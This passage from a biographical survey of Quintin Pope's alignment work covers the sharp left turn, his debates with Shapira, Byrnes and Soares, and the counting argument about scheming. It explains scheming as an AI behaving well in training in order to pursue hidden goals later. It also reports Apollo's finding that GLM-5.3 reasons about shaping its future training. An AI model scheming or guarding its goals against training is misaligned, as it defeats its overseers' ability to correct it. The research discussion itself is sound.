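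Byrnes thus leaves Pope's narrow claim about evolution mostly intact but weakens the reassurance Pope drew from it. Byrnes guessed that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, so they disagree less about speed than about whether an AI's trained motives would last through the transition.

### The Open Philanthropy prize

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest invited essays that might change how its staff thought about the timing and risks of advanced AI. It received 135 submissions and awarded $225,000 in prizes. Pope's essay on the sharp left turn won one of the two $50,000 first prizes.

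Some readers took the results as a sign that a major funder of AI safety was becoming less worried. An organiser replied that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own views, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. The organiser added that the entries had not changed those views much and that other staff might have chosen different winners. The prize shows that informed opponents thought the essay worth answering, but not which of its arguments they accepted.

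### Supervising AIs that improve AIs

Pope thought the route through training data was the riskier of his two routes to rapid progress, and he focused his mentoring on it. He mentored in the shard theory stream of MATS, where he worked with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. On 29 April 2023, Pope published their plans as *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs*. Jacques Thibodeau, an independent researcher, also worked on the agenda.

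Pope and his collaborators gave three reasons for concentrating on data. A model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while changes to its architecture don't seem to favour any particular values. Language models in 2023 were already good at sorting and rewriting text but far from human level at AI research. And new architectures seemed unlikely to break existing alignment methods.

They worried, among other things, that small faults could compound. Suppose a model has a slight bias against some group and its developers ask it to remove implausible texts from its successor's training data. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group, so the successor is more biased and removes even more from the next model's data. A writing style or a political opinion could grow stronger in the same way. Words could also drift from their usual meanings, making instructions in plain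 language less reliable.

To catch such changes, researchers need to compare a model with its successor. The usual tests measure qualities chosen in advance, such as toxicity, and miss anything nobody thought to measure. The agenda's first project was to collect many responses from both models, group them by topic, and have another model label each group. If the label is "positive statements about geese" and 90% of the group comes from the newer model, training has probably made the model more likely to praise geese. The second project was to measure whether a model stays stable while training itself. A call for applicants, *AISC project benchmarks for stable reflectivity*, offered it at AI Safety Camp 2024.

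Three years later, the first idea led to *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a paper by Pope, Thibodeau, Fern and Ajay Hayagreeve Balaji of Oregon State. They changed the method considerably. They group the prompts instead of the responses, so that both models answer the same questions. For each group, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference in plain words. A second language model then reads answers to prompts held back from the first, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description. The researchers keep a proposed difference only if the scores separate the two models being compared by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of proposals tested.

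They first tried this on a difference they had created themselves. They gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and did this for 36 personas with four runs each. In every run, at least one of the 35 groups of prompts about other personas led to a correct description of the hidden one. That standard is lenient, and it is more informative that 65% of the groups did so on average. The descriptions also separated the models well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.94 on similar prompts and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. However, the test was fairly easy because the team had chosen personas that show up clearly in open-ended writing.

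They then examined real modifications. One was reasoning distillation, in which a Llama model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Another was knowledge editing, a narrower change to the information stored in a model. The table shows how many proposed differences passed the test on average.

| Source of prompts | Differences proposed | Passed, reasoning distillation | Passed, knowledge editing |
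|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (statements of traits and views) | 135 | 108 | 41 |
| BOLD (prompts that may elicit stereotypes) | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Pope and colleagues say that the method distinguishes large interventions from subtle ones and does not report differences where none exist. The Persona results fit the first claim. But on BOLD, more differences passed for the narrower change, so the count alone is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The third modification was unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model. None of the three modifications involved a model training its successors over several rounds, the agenda's original concern.

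People outside Pope's group also use the agenda's name. *Make AI solve it*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists eight papers under "Supervising AIs improving AIs", but defines the field more broadly, including AIs that supervise stronger AIs.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

In October 2023 Pope debated Liron Shapira on Twitter. Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who shares most of Yudkowsky's views, put the chance of doom by 2040 at about 50%. Pope's estimate was 4%. According to the transcript Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope opened by saying alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He credited imitation of human examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people rate highly.

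Pope expected current alignment methods to work imperfectly on the first superintelligent systems, but well enough to prevent human extinction. He compared alignment to car suspension in the 1960s. A suspension from that time would fail in a modern sports car, but engineers knew how to keep improving it as cars got faster. He agreed that his view was more optimistic than OpenAI's, and thought the company had not adjusted its views enough in response to the evidence.

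Shapira objected that RLHF works only while people can judge the answers. He said a future model might propose a DNA sequence that looks harmless and wins approval, but kills everyone two days later. Pope doubted that an AI could become so capable in a field without data that distinguish good work from bad, and thought people could use the same data to guide it. This reply is weakest where an experiment can show that a design works but not that it is safe. Pope later gave a different answer, that a supervisor need not be as clever as the system it supervises. He said that fairly simple reward circuits in the brain shape the values of a much smarter learning system.

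They disagreed most about how far reasoning can take a mind beyond what it has learned. Shapira pointed to the Moon landings and to Einstein, who he thought had worked out special relativity from a few principles. Pope replied that Einstein already knew a lot about what physical laws look like. Shapira feared a system that could find effective actions for any goal, and thought AI development would tend to lead to one. Pope accepted that such a program could exist, but thought developers were very unlikely to stumble on it and would gain little from it. He also argued that even an AI that reasoned as well as Shapira feared would get its goals from its training data.

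An audience member asked what would stop someone from building a misaligned AI once aligned ones existed. Pope answered that computing power matters more than misalignment, so a lone bad actor would lose to everyone else, who would have far more resources. He was more worried that AI would make it cheap for bureaucracies to monitor and control people.

Neither changed the other's mind by much. Shapira said Pope had made survival slightly easier to imagine, but he was still unconvinced by Pope's account of how humans reached the Moon. Pope agreed that this was one of the weaker parts of his case, and that it was still somewhat mysterious how far logical reasoning can extend what a system learns from its data.

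## Work with Nora Belrose and the record since 2024

In late 2023 Pope began making his case against AI doom with Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. They launched a website, AI Optimists, and published an essay there called *AI is easy to control*. The essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, lower than the 5% and 4% Pope had given for doom earlier that year. Belrose explained that "optimism" meant a belief that alignment is easy, plus some ethical and political values, not a habit of expecting the best. The name still bothered some LessWrong users, one of whom asked Belrose not to create tribes where none had existed.

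### The case for easy control

The essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can offer rewards, punishments and role models, but they can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain. Children sometimes rebel, yet most grow up reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture. Developers have far more control over a neural network. They can read every weight, and gradient descent calculates how to change each one to bring the output closer to what they want. Pope and Belrose called this "white box" access and the parents' methods "black box".

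Developers also choose everything an AI reads or sees. They can test it in a simulated situation, reset its memory and repeat the test, which psychologists cannot do with people. Pope and Belrose thought that even a secret plan to kill people would tend not to survive training, because gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry behind it to improve performance. That is plausible for a plan that takes up capacity without improving performance, but doubtful for a plan to behave well until rebellion is safe, since such a plan would itself produce good performance during training.

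Pope and Belrose's other main argument was that an AI would learn human values well before it could overpower humanity. They reasoned that values can't be very complex, because children pick up their society's values within a few years and almost everyone understands them. They expected the AI to then want to stay moral as it grew more capable, and thought each controllable generation of AIs could help control the next.

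### Objections from Byrnes and Soares

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, granted for the sake of argument that control has an easy technical solution, but still thought a catastrophic AI takeover likely because somebody would fail to use the solution. Some people who badly want to win wars or make money will decide that the best way is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others will think it unethical to build AIs with no aspirations of their own, or will just want to see what happens. Byrnes did not believe anyone could weigh all this carefully and arrive at the essay's 1% estimate of takeover risk. This is a serious problem for the essay, because it estimates what will happen but argues mostly about what developers could do.

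Byrnes also objected that the essay generalises from language models. He expects the most powerful AI to learn more as a brain does, changing its weights while it thinks. Such an AI could form new beliefs just by thinking, as a person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed, so controlling what it sees would give only limited control over its beliefs. Its test results would be open to question once it learned anything new, even from the morning newspaper, because the system would have changed since the test. He also argued that people can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain's own learning erasing it.

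Belrose denied that the essay depended on language models, and said its arguments held wherever developers used white-box optimisation to align an AI. If the AI kept learning, developers could test it by letting it learn for a while in different environments. Such tests would catch some problems, but a short trial could miss the changes Byrnes had in mind, which would happen over years of work.

Byrnes also gave parents less credit than the essay did. He thought people are kind largely because of innate drives, and that nobody yet knew how those drives work. RLHF approximates adults' preferences without copying those drives, which he compared to capturing someone's sense of humour without whatever in the brain makes people laugh.

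Nate Soares, whose "sharp left turn" argument Pope had criticised that April, was blunter. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) said he had only skimmed the essay and was unimpressed. He wrote that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them, and that researchers who did understand them would probably learn how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it. He also thought the essay confused knowing what people want, which will be easy for an AI, with caring about it. In his example, an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann might use that style of reasoning to notice that it was not human, and then ask what it wanted for itself before helping its developers.

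Pope replied that Soares had "completely misunderstood" the white-box argument, which was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that gradient descent gives more control than outside rewards do, even if the person running it has no idea how the network works. He also said the essay's claims about values concerned what an AI would base its decisions on, not only what it would know. Pope thought human values were easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so he expected an AI to be aligned before it could destroy civilisation by itself. He was annoyed that Soares had skimmed the essay just long enough to match it to arguments Soares had already dismissed.

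The clarification shows that Soares misread the essay in his first point. But gradient descent gives fine control only over what developers measure, which is mostly behaviour on training examples. Two networks could behave identically on those examples for different reasons, and developers who don't understand the networks may be unable to tell them apart. If Pope is right about the order of learning, this may not matter much. His claim is empirical, though, and neither he nor Soares proposed an experiment to test it in their exchange.

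### The counting argument

Some researchers think training is likely to produce bad hidden motives, a possibility that AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined in his report *Scheming AIs*. Scheming means behaving well during training in order to pursue other goals later. An AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour during training helps with nearly all of them. So there are more possible schemers, and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

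Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to give the right answers to new problems, while one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers to them. There are therefore more possible networks that memorise, and training should nearly always produce one of those, but in practice it rarely does.

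They worked out the numbers for a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function here is a complete list of answers, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

The share of these that also solve more than half the unseen problems was too small for their software to compute, but the real network generalised.

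Networks can fail in this way. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to do badly on new data, and these scored almost perfectly on the training examples but no better than chance on other data. Many such networks lay close to the path of ordinary training, but ordinary training still ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope thought both counting arguments wrongly treated every possibility as equally likely. A die could come to rest in any number of orientations, but it almost never balances on a corner. They also rejected the idea that an AI has a planning engine with a separate goal slot that training could fill with anything. In their view, which is close to shard theory, an AI learns many habits that switch on in different situations, and people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

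They gave the example of a hospital AI that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If it searched through more plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example works well for a classifier with one narrow job, but is less convincing for a system that understands its own situation and can reason about how to achieve its goals.

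The essay concluded that the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less." Turner (2024) agreed with the essay's main argument, quoted a draft of it at length in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and wrote that the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the programs, or the settings of a network's weights, that produce each function. Many programs can produce the same function, and far more produce a simple function than a complicated one.

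In a toy example, every program is exactly 100 bits long. If the rule for addition takes up 10 bits, the other 90 can be anything, so 2^90 programs add correctly. If storing the training answers takes 50 bits, only 2^50 programs memorise them, even counting every way those programs could behave on new problems. The programs that add outnumber the memorisers by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. If we count programs this way, we should expect networks to generalise, so the parody argument fails.

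Byrnes applied the same reasoning to goals in a later comment on the essay. A specification that reads "the goal is helpfulness" has to spell out helpfulness, while one that reads only "the goal is" and takes whatever random bits come next is shorter and covers far more cases. Most of the resulting goals would be bad. Byrnes added that all would fit the training data, because an AI capable of scheming would give the right answers whatever its goal was.

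This defeats the parody, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. Hubinger himself said that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do the count. Byrnes was assuming an AI that could already plan and deceive, and he accepted that deception takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Another commenter pointed to a video game experiment in which an AI was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed this, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new data. The argument was still going in May 2026, when a post called *counting arguments in ai safety* cited both Turner's essay and the one by Belrose and Pope.

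Later evidence makes 0.1% look too low. On 15 October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. A schemer would need to reason similarly. However, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it attributed to its developers, whereas the counting argument predicts a more or less random goal. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The report therefore makes scheming more plausible but gives little support to the counting argument.

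### What networks learn first

Belrose and Pope promised a later post on the inductive biases of neural networks. None appears on Pope's list of posts up to April 2025, but the two had already addressed part of the topic in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), a technical paper written with Fern and three EleutherAI researchers and first posted in the same month as the essay. Open Philanthropy funded the work, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper tested the hypothesis that networks learn the simplest statistics of their data first and more complicated ones later. For images, the simplest statistic is the average value of each pixel. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, come next, followed by relations among three or more pixels.

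A Taylor expansion suggests why this might happen. For a single input x with mean μ, a network's expected loss L (a measure of its error) is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 × variance + L‴(μ)/6 × third central moment + …

The denominators grow quickly from term to term (2, 6, 24 and so on), so the complicated statistics should have little effect on the loss at the start of training. Training then makes the network more sensitive to them. The team offered this argument as motivation for the hypothesis, not as a proof.

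They trained image classifiers on ordinary datasets and tested them throughout training. In one test, they edited images from one class to match the means and covariances of another, changing each image as little as possible. An aeroplane edited to match the statistics of birds still looks something like an aeroplane, but a network that relies on those statistics should classify it as a bird. With ten classes, random guessing would assign the new label 10% of the time, and a network unaffected by the edit should assign it much less often. ConvNeXt networks assigned the new label more than 40% of the time after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps.

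In another test, the team generated artificial images that shared a class's simple statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Those based on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, looked nothing like birds or trucks to a person. On some datasets, though, networks early in training did better on artificial images with independently chosen pixels than on real ones. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched only the simplest statistics, and later on those that also matched covariances. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below chance. Network size made little difference.

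To extend the idea to text, the researchers proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer combinations correspond to the same series of statistics. They then generated nonsense text with the token or token-pair frequencies of the data used to train Pythia, a family of EleutherAI language models. The models became good at predicting this text within 64 to 256 training steps, got worse until about step 1,024, and then improved again. The later improvement probably came from the models using patterns within each text, since the largest model's predictions got better as the text went on. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

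These results are good evidence against treating training as a random draw from all possible networks. The work also continues Pope's earlier interest in which computations training strengthens. But the results do little to settle the dispute over scheming, because Hubinger and Byrnes also assume that training favours simplicity. The networks also relied less on simple statistics as training went on, and scheming, if it develops at all, would presumably develop late.

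### Less than 1%, and who controls AI

In Oregon State University's profile of 14 February 2024, Pope put the probability of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%. The profile does not define the phrase, so the figure may not be directly comparable with his earlier ones. Pope said he and others who shared his view were preparing resources to present it to the public.

He was more concerned about what people would do with AI. He thought the public worried too little about a few organisations controlling most of it. He also feared more effective censorship and a "values lock-in", in which social progress stops. These worries rest on the same premise as his optimism, that "AI is ultimately a lot easier to control than people are", which makes it as useful to a censor as to anyone else.

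Pope had argued this at more length on the EA Forum in 2023. He expected governments, companies and rich individuals to become able to turn money directly into loyal intelligence, and thought GPT-4 was plausibly already good enough to search a population's messages for forbidden opinions. He did not oppose all regulation on these grounds. He thought a pause that applied to every leading lab would probably reduce centralisation by letting others catch up, while a pause for only half of them would help the other half get further ahead.

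### Since February 2024

In April 2025, the counting essay, dated 27 February 2024, was still the newest post on Pope's list. The list leaves out comments, so he may have continued to join discussions. His published work since the essay has mostly been academic, including the 2025 microbiome paper and the 2026 paper on unexpected side effects of changing a language model.

Pope has probably completed his doctorate, but the evidence is limited. The university still described him as a doctoral student in February 2024. When Shapira released their 2023 debate as a podcast episode in March 2026, the episode page listed him as "Dr. Quintin Pope, PhD". In the recording, Pope says he is a fifth-year student, so the title must come from later information or be a mistake. The page's introduction gives no dissertation title, date of award or employer, and none of these has turned up elsewhere. His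 recent papers with Fern show that they still work together, but do not establish what position he holds.
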